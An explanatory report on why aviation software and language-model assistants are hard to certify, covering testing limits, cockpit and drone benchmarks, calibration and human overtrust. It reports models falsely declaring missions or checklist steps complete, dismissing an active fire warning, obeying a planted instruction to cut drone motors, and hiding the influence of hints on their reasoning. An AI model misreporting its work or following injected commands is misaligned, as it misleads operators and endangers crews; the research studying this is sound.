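Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

Testers who have seen n successes and no failures want to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

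(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than once in 100 trials. The same limit would apply to Merlin's autonomous test flights if 300 of them went perfectly. At the same confidence level, the exact formula shows that Garmin Autoland's single emergency landing rules out only failure rates above 95%.

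To show a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, testers need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand aircraft would need 340 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then correct the fault, they have strictly speaking built a different system, and the count starts again.

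The calculation assumes the testers know nothing about the system beforehand, which ignores what engineers learn from studying a design for years. Someone with good reason to expect a very small p needs fewer failure-free hours of testing, but most of their confidence then comes from that reason rather than the test. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, concluded that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

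### Attempts to get round the limit

For mechanical and electrical systems, manufacturers reach one in a billion by combining more modest claims about individual parts. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, which testers can show with about 300,000 pump-hours without a failure, spread over many copies. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion. But a shared power supply could stop both pumps at once, so the FAA expects manufacturers to search for common causes of failure.

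This approach is hard to apply to software because two copies of the same program make the same mistake on the same input. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered whether separately written versions would do better. Suppose three teams write three versions, each wrong on one input in a million, and a voting program takes the majority answer. If the errors were independent, two versions would be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. However, programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

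Testers also cannot verify, at the failure rates that matter, that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose the real rate is once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would judge the system to be about a thousand times safer than it is.

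Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined "reliability growth" models, which extrapolate from the drop in a program's failure rate as programmers fix faults. In one data set, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that kept each of six programs from meeting the target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

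The most promising way to shorten such testing is to run it faster than real time. A flight-control computer may process ten or more inputs every second, which leaves little room to speed it up, but Butler and Finelli accept that testers could verify very high reliability in a system that receives one input a day if each test took a fraction of a second. This exception matters more for language models than it did for the software of 1993. Suppose a crew asks an advisory model one question per flight hour. Testing 3 billion hours of use would then take 3 billion questions, which 10,000 copies of the model, each taking five seconds per answer, could get through in about 17 days. It would be harder to find 3 billion different questions in the same mix that crews will actually ask, and a dependable way to mark the answers.

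Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software at the required level. Industry could either lower the requirement or stop trying to show by experiment that software meets it. They also predicted that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent without a major change in methods. That prediction looks too pessimistic for airliners. The FAA kept the old probability figures in 2024 because service experience had shown that they resulted in an acceptable level of safety. The statistical limit on testing still applies, though, so the evidence for approving this software before it entered service had to come largely from sources other than failure-free hours.

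### Assurance through requirements

Confidence in the reliability of aviation software comes mainly from control over how engineers write it. According to the FAA, exhaustive testing may suit a simple system, but a complex one has too many possible states for anyone to test or even list. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous the work has to be. For software, the FAA recognises an industry standard called DO-178.

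To apply this method to the altitude-hold rule, engineers might start with the 65-foot limit and break it into smaller requirements until one specifies the commanded climb rate for any altitude error. A programmer writes code for this requirement. If K is 5 per minute, a tester enters an error of 40 feet and checks that the code commands a climb of 200 feet per minute. Records link the requirement, the code and the test, so a reviewer can look for untested requirements and for code that no requirement calls for and that might do something unexpected. For the most critical software, testers also measure how much of the code the tests have exercised, and people who did not write the code check the work.

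Verifying flight software does not produce a failure rate. One standard gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting software reliability because they did not yield results "in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, does recommend statistical testing, but warns that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. For flight software, "verified" therefore means that engineers have shown that the software conforms to its requirements. They infer from this that failures will be very rare, and the service record later supports that inference.

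The analysis also makes an assumption about how pilots respond to failures. Because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error, specialists judge whether the crew would recognise a failure and could respond in time without excessive workload, using simulator tests if necessary. If they judge that the crew could, the manufacturer may treat the response as successful. This is reasonable for an alert crew, but a crew that trusts the system too much and has stopped watching it may not respond as assumed, and the calculated probability would not reflect this.

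### Why learned systems fit this method badly

No reviewer can identify which numbers in a language model implement a particular requirement, such as one about the left fuel pump. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is also little help, because the program that runs the model may use almost every line to answer a single question. The deeper problem is that there is no list of correct answers to test the model against. According to Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, this is one reason nobody can formally verify a language model with today's methods.

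New assurance methods for machine learning move some of the requirements to the training data. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and matching tests up the other. EASA has extended this to a W for components that learn. For a camera system that finds runways, the developers would specify which runways, light and weather the training pictures must cover, check that the pictures cover them, train the model, and verify it on separate pictures before installing it. This makes the tested conditions explicit, but it does not remove the statistical limit. If the model makes no errors on 10,000 separate pictures, the developers can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

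The W also assumes that the developer controls the training, but a company that builds a cockpit assistant on another firm's general-purpose language model does not. The first industry standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft in November 2026. Ramos Silva and Burke report that its first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. It also excludes models that continue to change in service. The runway finder could qualify under this standard. No comparable method exists yet for language models, and EASA's draft guidance would confine them to minor roles.

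### Twelve language models in a simulated cockpit

Most evidence about language models in aviation currently comes from sampled tests. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most thorough. It uses a simulated cockpit in which models handle emergencies on two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180.

The model takes the role of pilot monitoring. It can read instruments and set switches, while an imaginary captain flies the aircraft and does not intervene. Some facts, such as whether a fire is still burning, are hidden from the model and change only after it takes the necessary steps. The simulator executes dangerous commands and records them. A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal in the procedure and never breaks a safety rule. A violation still counts if the model later corrects it.

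The 73 tasks cover 12 kinds of emergency, with 259 safety rules drawn from the manufacturers' handbooks. Twelve models attempted each task three times, for 2,628 runs in all. The models had no access to handbooks or checklists, so they had to recall the procedures from training.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did best and completed 72.6% of its runs fully and safely. It succeeded in all three runs on 39 of the 73 tasks, or 53.4%. The weakest model completed 12.3% of its runs, and the twelve together managed 39%. If GPT-5.6-sol had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have gone three for three on only about 38% of them, so its failures must cluster on particular kinds of task. The results for the three highest-scoring models show how large the differences are:

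| Emergency | Runs per model | GPT-5.6-sol | gemini-3.5-flash | qwen3.7-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure in flight, Piper | 36 | 97% | 86% | 100% |
| Landing without engine power, Cessna | 24 | 92% | 25% | 25% |
| Engine fire in flight, Cessna | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Engine fire in flight, Piper | 12 | 8% | 67% | 8% |
| Electrical fire in flight, Cessna | 30 | 47% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6-sol handled all six engine-fire runs on the Cessna but only one of twelve on the Piper. The two procedures also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing aircraft. Still, a flying school that tested the model on Cessna fires and then used it in a Piper would have greatly overestimated its reliability there. Even for the Cessna, six successes were weak evidence, since they rule out only failure rates above 39%.

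When an engine is on fire, the Piper's handbook tells the pilot to open the cowl flap on that side, a small door that lets cooling air out of the engine compartment. Yuan and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models and found that three of them had closed the flap to starve the fire of air, in a total of 29 failed runs. This sounds sensible enough that a pilot without the handbook open might well accept it. A second language model would be a poor check on the first, because different models made the same mistake for the same reason, much like Knight and Leveson's programmers.

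Greater general ability helped less with errors that came from mistaken reasoning shared across models. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on 40% of the 20 tasks in the four kinds of emergency where models shared such reasoning, compared with 80% of 20 other tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard.

A more alarming failure occurred during a simulated electrical fire on the Cessna. The model deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery on, reasoning that it should probably stay ready for normal operation. The battery kept supplying power, so the fire kept burning. The model then read the warning panel five times, and each time it showed ELECTRICAL FIRE. It treated the warning as left over from a fire that was already out, opened the cabin vents, restored electrical power and ended the task. Another model, qwen3.7-max, dismissed the same active warning as "likely a latched warning from the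 event".

In other runs, a model's final report listed a step as completed when the model had never carried it out. In a real cockpit, a false report like this could be worse than no report, because a pilot who reads that the standby battery is off has less reason to look at the switch.

The most common fault was inconsistency. In 54% of the 557 failed runs that Yuan and colleagues examined, a model gave no reason for omitting a step it had performed in another run of the same kind of emergency, or for undoing a correct setting. Of GPT-5.6-sol's 25 recorded omissions, 22 were steps it had carried out in another attempt at the same task. It evidently had the information but did not use it reliably. A checklist that requires the model to tick off each step might do a lot to correct this.

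The headline score is also strict, because a run fails if it leaves any required item undone or breaks a safety rule. Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,068 achieved the essential outcomes but left another required item undone, 516 missed something essential, and 20 completed every goal but broke a safety rule. GPT-5.6-sol broke a safety rule in fewer than 3% of its runs. A crew might have landed safely after many of the incomplete runs, although the same omission can matter a great deal in another emergency.

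The test leaves out much of what would determine whether such a model is useful. It does not supply the handbook, which a commercial product presumably would, and which could prevent many of the errors. In other ways the test is easier than real flight, because the simulated captain never interrupts or changes the plan, and the aircraft does not lose height while the model produces its answer. The test includes no airliners and no human pilots for comparison. The figures apply only to these twelve models in this set-up, and newer models would probably score higher.

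Long exchanges add another difficulty, because an early mistake can make later ones more likely. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller on a real 36-message light-aircraft flight. The models reproduced the form of controllers' speech well and its operational content less well. In one run, a model that had begun acknowledging everything answered "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and given the pilot the next frequency. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, it answered the same message correctly. Successive answers are therefore not independent, so testers cannot calculate the success rate for a whole flight simply by multiplying the success rates for single answers.

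### Language models that predict or control flight

Emergency procedures consist of separate steps, which suits a system that produces text, but controlling an aircraft's path means handling numbers that change continuously. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on 708 segments of real light-aircraft flights. The models had to predict the aircraft's next position and attitude from recent readings. In a closer comparison with conventional forecasting programs, the best conventional program had an average error of 7.0, against 11.3 to 13.6 for the language models. The error score combines different kinds of measurement, so it is useful mainly for comparison. The language models did worst in climb and approach, where their errors rose above 13 while the best conventional program's stayed below 8.

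Many of those models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and the task was to predict a path, not fly it. Still, the result suggests that an ordinary forecasting program is better for this narrow job. It also shows that good performance in cruise is weak evidence of good performance on approach, when a crew has the least time to recover.

Drones let researchers test a model's control of an aircraft without risking a crew. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ten models. Each model receives the drone's camera view and chooses to fly towards a point, turn, stop to think, or declare that it has arrived. Conventional software carries out the movement. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 64.4% of simulated flights. It reached a visible, stationary target 87.5% of the time, but a moving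 target that it first had to find only 47.5% of the time.

GPT-5 did better on those moving targets, at 65%, apparently because it was faster, taking about 1.4 seconds per decision compared with 3.5 for Gemini. An airliner in cruise covers more than 800 metres in 3.5 seconds, which is one reason to leave continuous pitch control to an autopilot even if a language model chooses the destination.

Park and colleagues also trained a small, fast model for drone control. Training raised its success rate in simulated flights from 0 to 31%, still well behind the leading general models. On a real drone it outperformed them, so anyone choosing between these models on simulated scores alone would have picked the wrong one, even though the researchers found that simulation results broadly carried over to real flight.

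Ramos Silva and Burke connected 22 language-model configurations to standard drone autopilots and scored 1,037 flights, all but 27 of them in simulation. The pass rate depended heavily on what they counted. With one autopilot, eight of the eleven main models passed at least 90% of six routine missions. One mission required the drone to hover for about ten seconds, but the original scoring did not include how long it hovered. When the researchers included hover time, only one model reached 90%. A language model has no clock of its own, and only 26 of 110 hovers came within two seconds of the requested ten.

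These pass rates are probably somewhat too high because the researchers reran some failed trials after fixing faults in their own software but did not similarly rerun the successful ones. A simple script with no language model passed all eight missions it flew on that autopilot, with exact timing. The models were useful for less predictable requests, such as finding the nearest hospital with a map service, flying there and returning, which they did in 37 of 51 trials.

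The 27 real flights took place inside netted cages, and 25 succeeded. Most of the safety evidence comes from simulation. When the researchers ordered models to fly outside a permitted zone, the models declined in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62, a separate program that enforced the boundary blocked the command, and no aircraft left the zone. A confirmation step that depended on the model was much less effective. The researchers planted a malicious instruction to cut the motors, and the software required the model to confirm with a one-time code. One model returned the code and cut the motors in all ten of its trials, though the simulated aircraft was on the ground each time.

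Across the whole project, 124 flights failed, and in 62 of them the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. In 28 of those cases, a message from the researchers' software contributed to the error, for example "success" when the software had accepted a movement command but the drone had not yet moved. In the other 34, nothing the software reported supported the claim. One model reported its mission complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point.

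## Why confident wording is believed

An operator who reads that a drone's mission is complete cannot tell from the words whether the drone has landed or is hovering a kilometre away. Language models tend to word their wrong answers much like their right ones, and people in experiments have had great difficulty telling the two kinds of answer apart. This is partly because of how developers train and grade the models and partly because of how people read.

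### Internal confidence, stated confidence and accuracy

Internal confidence is the probability a model computes for its answer. Stated confidence is how certain the wording makes the answer sound, whether through a number ("90% sure"), a phrase ("I think") or the absence of a hedge. Accuracy is how often such answers are right.

A model's internal confidence, stated confidence and accuracy can all differ. Suppose an engineer collects 100 fuel-system questions on which a model gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.55. When the engineer asks how sure it is, the model outputs "90%" every time. The engineer marks the answers and finds 70 correct. The model's accuracy is 70%, so its internal confidence of 55% was too low and its stated confidence of 90% was too high.

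Researchers usually measure a model's internal confidence on a multiple-choice question by reading the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D as the next piece of text, and rescaling them to add up to one. For example, if the four letters get 0.36, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to 0.80, the model's internal confidence in A is 0.36 ÷ 0.80, or 45%. Open questions are harder because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Researchers often show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of "true". They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, which works even when a company hides the model's probabilities.

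Users normally don't see these figures and have to form their own estimate from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) gives an invented example in which a model's internal confidence in answer C is 0.46. A person who reads the model's explanation puts the chance that C is correct at 0.95, but the correct answer is A.

### Why models guess instead of admitting doubt

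Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, however small its chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep producing plausible falsehoods because developers optimise them to do well on such tests. OpenAI's summary for general readers, which has the same title, gives the example of a widely used chatbot that was asked for Kalai's birthday and produced three different dates, all wrong. Even a random date has about one chance in 365 of scoring a point.

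A different scoring rule would change the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala, who worked on the research of the same name, proposes giving a model one point for a correct answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If the penalty for an error is nine points, guessing raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above 90%.

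Grading is only part of the explanation, because some errors arise earlier, when a model learns to predict text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that this training makes some errors unavoidable on facts that appear only once or so in the training text, even if the text contains no mistakes. Recurring patterns such as grammar are not subject to these errors. A model may have processed thousands of instructions of the form "switch on the left pump" but only one sentence about which pump suits a particular warning on a particular aircraft. It could then produce a correctly phrased instruction that names the wrong pump. The air traffic control experiment by Ghazanfari and colleagues fits this account, since their models reproduced the form of controllers' speech better than its content.

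The theory explains guessing better than it explains tone, because a test that marks only the final answer neither rewards nor penalises the word "probably". Steyvers and colleagues suggest two further causes. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, which may teach models to be too convincing. Once a model has produced an answer, the text that follows also tends to support it, because supporting text is the most likely continuation. They tested neither idea, but later work is relevant to both.

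Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. After it, the models answered about five percentage points more questions correctly, but their expected calibration error (ECE), the typical gap between internal confidence and accuracy, rose by about 0.16 on average. It went from 0.04 to 0.14 for Qwen3 30B, and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

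The researchers then showed each model a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. One version presented the answer as the model's own earlier reply, and the other presented it as the user's. The models rated the same answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers read the probability the model assigned to "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "high". These averages include wrong answers, because the researchers tested all four options for every question.

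The size of the effect varied widely, from a rise of 35 points in stated percentages for Qwen3 30B to 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. The study did not include the large commercial models that a cockpit product might use. The result is still a reason to be wary of asking a model "are you sure?" after it has answered, since the model may rate the answer more highly simply because it appears in the model's own turn of the conversation.

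### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy in 2026

The best recent models can state their confidence about as usefully as a careful person, at least on multiple-choice questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and things nobody could work out, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day.

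The answers were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time will score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models.

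Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer scored almost the same. The model answered more questions correctly, but the volunteer's confidence added more information about which answers were right. The model got 82.7% of the questions right, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was 28% lower. The volunteer got 70.5% right, and stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, about twice the volunteer's actual score. One volunteer is too few to show how people in general would do.

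Earlier studies usually found models' stated confidence too high, but Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four categories, which is the safer error. Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* reports a less encouraging result. Across 17 models, larger ones reasoned better but were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and long chains of reasoning made this harder. The two results are compatible because a Brier score improves when a model simply gets more answers right.

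Asking a model the same question several times may reveal more than asking how sure it is. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, internal confidence and agreement among repeated answers. All three had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04, on partly different sets of questions. But agreement did more than twice as well as stated confidence at sorting answers into more and less reliable groups. Repeated runs could therefore expose a step that a model omits only sometimes, as GPT-5.6-sol did in the simulated cockpit, but not a mistake that it makes every time.

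Withholding a model's doubtful answers currently means losing many correct ones too. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence typically separates right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a quarter of a model's answers are wrong, a developer who withholds the least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong will also discard 52% of the correct answers at an AUC of 0.71, or about 28% at 0.85. Even a 5% error rate would be far too high for a safety-critical function.

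It also matters when a model states its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for a confidence figure before and after they solved each problem. In mathematics, the AUC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.50 beforehand, no better than guessing, and 0.79 afterwards. The improvement was modest for factual recall questions.

Small models, at least, seem to be bad at stating their confidence in the middle of a task. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four small open models solve mathematics problems and state their confidence after each step. At the step containing the first error, their average stated confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. The models could often recover when the doubt came from outside. When Theron changed the figure at that step to 10%, they corrected more of their errors, but the same change at correct steps made them abandon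 sound reasoning. An emergency procedure is also a sequence of steps, so a confidence figure that stays near 100% throughout would give a crew no sign of where an error occurred.

A model's stated confidence may be informative in one kind of task and misleading in another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age from written answers. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. This was one narrow task that included an item built to mislead, and one of the models was the old GPT-4o.

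### How people judge a model's explanations

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a language model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each of them 40 questions with the model's answers. The multiple-choice questions came from a test ranging from high-school to professional level, and the short-answer questions were trivia. In the first experiment, 122 people read the model's ordinary explanation, without any confidence figures, and estimated the probability that its answer was right.

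Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well:

| Model | Type of question | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would favour the right one about six times in ten. The computation that produced the answers contained much more information about their reliability than the explanations did.

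Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the multiple-choice questions. This finding is less certain because the researchers chose questions to cover the range of the models' internal confidence fairly evenly, which included an unusual number on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of the selected questions correctly. Some participants may have had a fair idea of the model's usual accuracy but applied it to an unusually hard set. The choice of questions does not explain why participants had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' internal confidence did this better on the same questions.

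In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that the researchers had varied in confidence and length. Each began by expressing low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"), and was either long, short or a single sentence giving only the answer and the level of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the single sentence. The extra text did not help them judge, as their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference too small to show that either was better.

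The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence, so some participants read "I am not sure" above an answer for which that confidence was high. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects the model's confidence, the researchers analyzed only the responses where the two happened to match. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better, though still less well than the model's own figures. This analysis was a simulation, because no participant used a system whose wording was consistently informative. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more.

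Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence helped participants judge its answers but did not change the accuracy of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose an answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to replace it. A pilot in the same position could consult the manufacturer's checklist, so a warning could be more useful in a cockpit than in this experiment.

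The models are now old, and nobody appears to have directly repeated the experiment with recent ones. The closest comparison is a larger study of what happens when people can also read a model's reasoning.

### Reasoning traces

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. The trace looks like a way to check the answer, and companies promote it as a form of transparency. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explaining Too Much?* with 559 people, who each solved ten logic problems of the kind used in American law-school admissions. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third had to read the full trace before pressing a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models were right exactly half the time.

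| | Answer only | Summary of reasoning | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AUC of confidence in own answers | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Summaries raised trust slightly without improving performance or calibration. This comparison is clean because both groups used GPT-5. The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret because GPT-5's full traces are not available, so that group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models got the same number of problems right, but the quality of their writing may have differed.

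These AUCs measure how well people's confidence separated their own right answers from their wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured something different but found close values. These AUCs show that people still discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers when they work with a newer model, but they don't show that newer models' explanations are as uninformative as GPT-3.5's.

Participants described using the traces in different ways. About a third of those who saw full traces mainly took their answers from the model, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Around a fifth worked out their own answer first, then compared it with the model's. Some found the traces too long and asked for a shorter version. People who said they planned and monitored their thinking more carefully overestimated their scores slightly more. An airline therefore could not identify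 good checkers just by asking pilots how carefully they check.

Even a careful reader may not find the real reason for a model's answer in its reasoning trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of three models and found that the hints reliably changed their answers. When asked, the models consistently failed to acknowledge the hints' influence.

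### Warmth and institutional backing

A friendly tone may also increase agreement, but the evidence is limited. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions with a chatbot's answers, three of them correct. About half the participants saw the answers in a neutral tone. The others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

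When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues present this as an indirect effect of warmth on overreliance. However, the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The effect across all answers also missed that threshold (p = 0.077). The warm chatbot did not measurably reduce participants' accuracy on the questions it got wrong. The simplest reading is that warmth may make people somewhat more likely to agree, whether or not the answer is right.

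The differences between people were much clearer. Participants could search the web at any time, and 82 of them visited ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it.

Institutional backing could matter even more in a cockpit, where pilots might use a model on a tablet issued by the airline. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on people who use AI systems to get something done, and found that direct studies of systems offered by an organisation are rare. A company's name on the screen might make people less inclined to check the output, but no one has established that it does. In one legal case the review describes, Air Canada argued that the chatbot on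 its website was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the misleading information the chatbot gave.

Trust in an institution can be reasonable, since an airline's approval of a thoroughly tested system is good evidence that the system is reliable overall. But even well-founded institutional trust would make people more likely to believe the system's errors as well as its correct statements.

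### Competing explanations

People may believe confident wording because they treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. Text that is easy to read and well organised makes readers feel they understand it, and they mistake that feeling for evidence that the content is true. This explanation fits the findings that longer explanations increased belief without helping anyone judge, and that summaries raised trust but not performance. Fernandes and colleagues also found that people who enjoyed using the system more overestimated their scores more, and that enjoyment predicted this better than trust did. But enjoyment and trust were closely correlated, and the researchers varied neither independently, so this is weak evidence about cause.

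Another explanation is based on the norms of human conversation. People generally assume that a cooperative speaker is telling the truth, and Blanchard and colleagues note that they seldom assess whether this is so unless something prompts them. A considerate colleague who is unsure will usually say so, so the absence of a hedge suggests that the colleague is sure. The same inference fails for a language model, because its training may have done little to encourage hedging. This account can also explain the effect of length, since people who can explain an answer in detail often do know more.

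A simpler possibility is that readers have nothing else to judge an answer by. Most participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues knew little about the subjects, and they did slightly worse than the models on the multiple-choice questions. The logic problems in the other experiment needed no specialist knowledge. People scored about six out of ten on them, compared with five for the models, so they must have rejected some of the wrong answers. This suggests that people do use an answer's content when they can follow it. However, the two experiments differed in many other ways, and neither included a group working without a model.

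Lack of other evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because many of Yazan and colleagues' participants ignored a search button next to the answer. Feeling knowledgeable also did little to protect people. Participants who considered themselves familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who rated their own expertise highly judged the model's answers no more accurately than other participants did. Both studies relied on self-reported knowledge. It would be better to show the same explanations to people with proven expertise and test whether length still swayed them.

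Readers' response to expressed doubt is the strongest evidence that they are not simply gullible. In all three versions of the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people believed answers with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Readers who responded only to fluency would have paid little attention to those words. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements improved without any training. These results favour the conversational explanation, and they place much of the fault with systems that leave out information their readers would have used. Fluency may also influence belief, since the length of the answers did.

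None of these experiments tested pilots, who would know far more about a fuel system than most participants knew about their questions. But checklists and controllers' instructions deliberately omit hedges so that crews can act quickly, and pilots usually have good reason to believe them. This practice has risks even between people, as when the controller at Überlingen misstated the other aircraft's direction. A language model that answers in the style of a checklist would sound equally certain, but its answers would not have had the engineering review that makes a real checklist trustworthy.

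## How experience with a system changes trust

Daily use can teach a pilot how far to trust a model that diagnoses faults only if the model fails often enough for the pilot to encounter a failure, and the pilot both notices the failure and traces it to the model. Suppose the model names the wrong fuel pump. If the pump runs dry in an empty tank, the crew may see nothing unusual, and a mechanic may replace the pump weeks later without knowing why it wore out. If an engine falters, the crew may blame the fault that set off the original warning and never learn that the model was wrong.

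### Learning with and without the right answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn with and without being told the right answer. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard enough that participants got only about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered those five again.

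In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to support, right or wrong, so they controlled how often it was right over the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, the model always opposed the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched.

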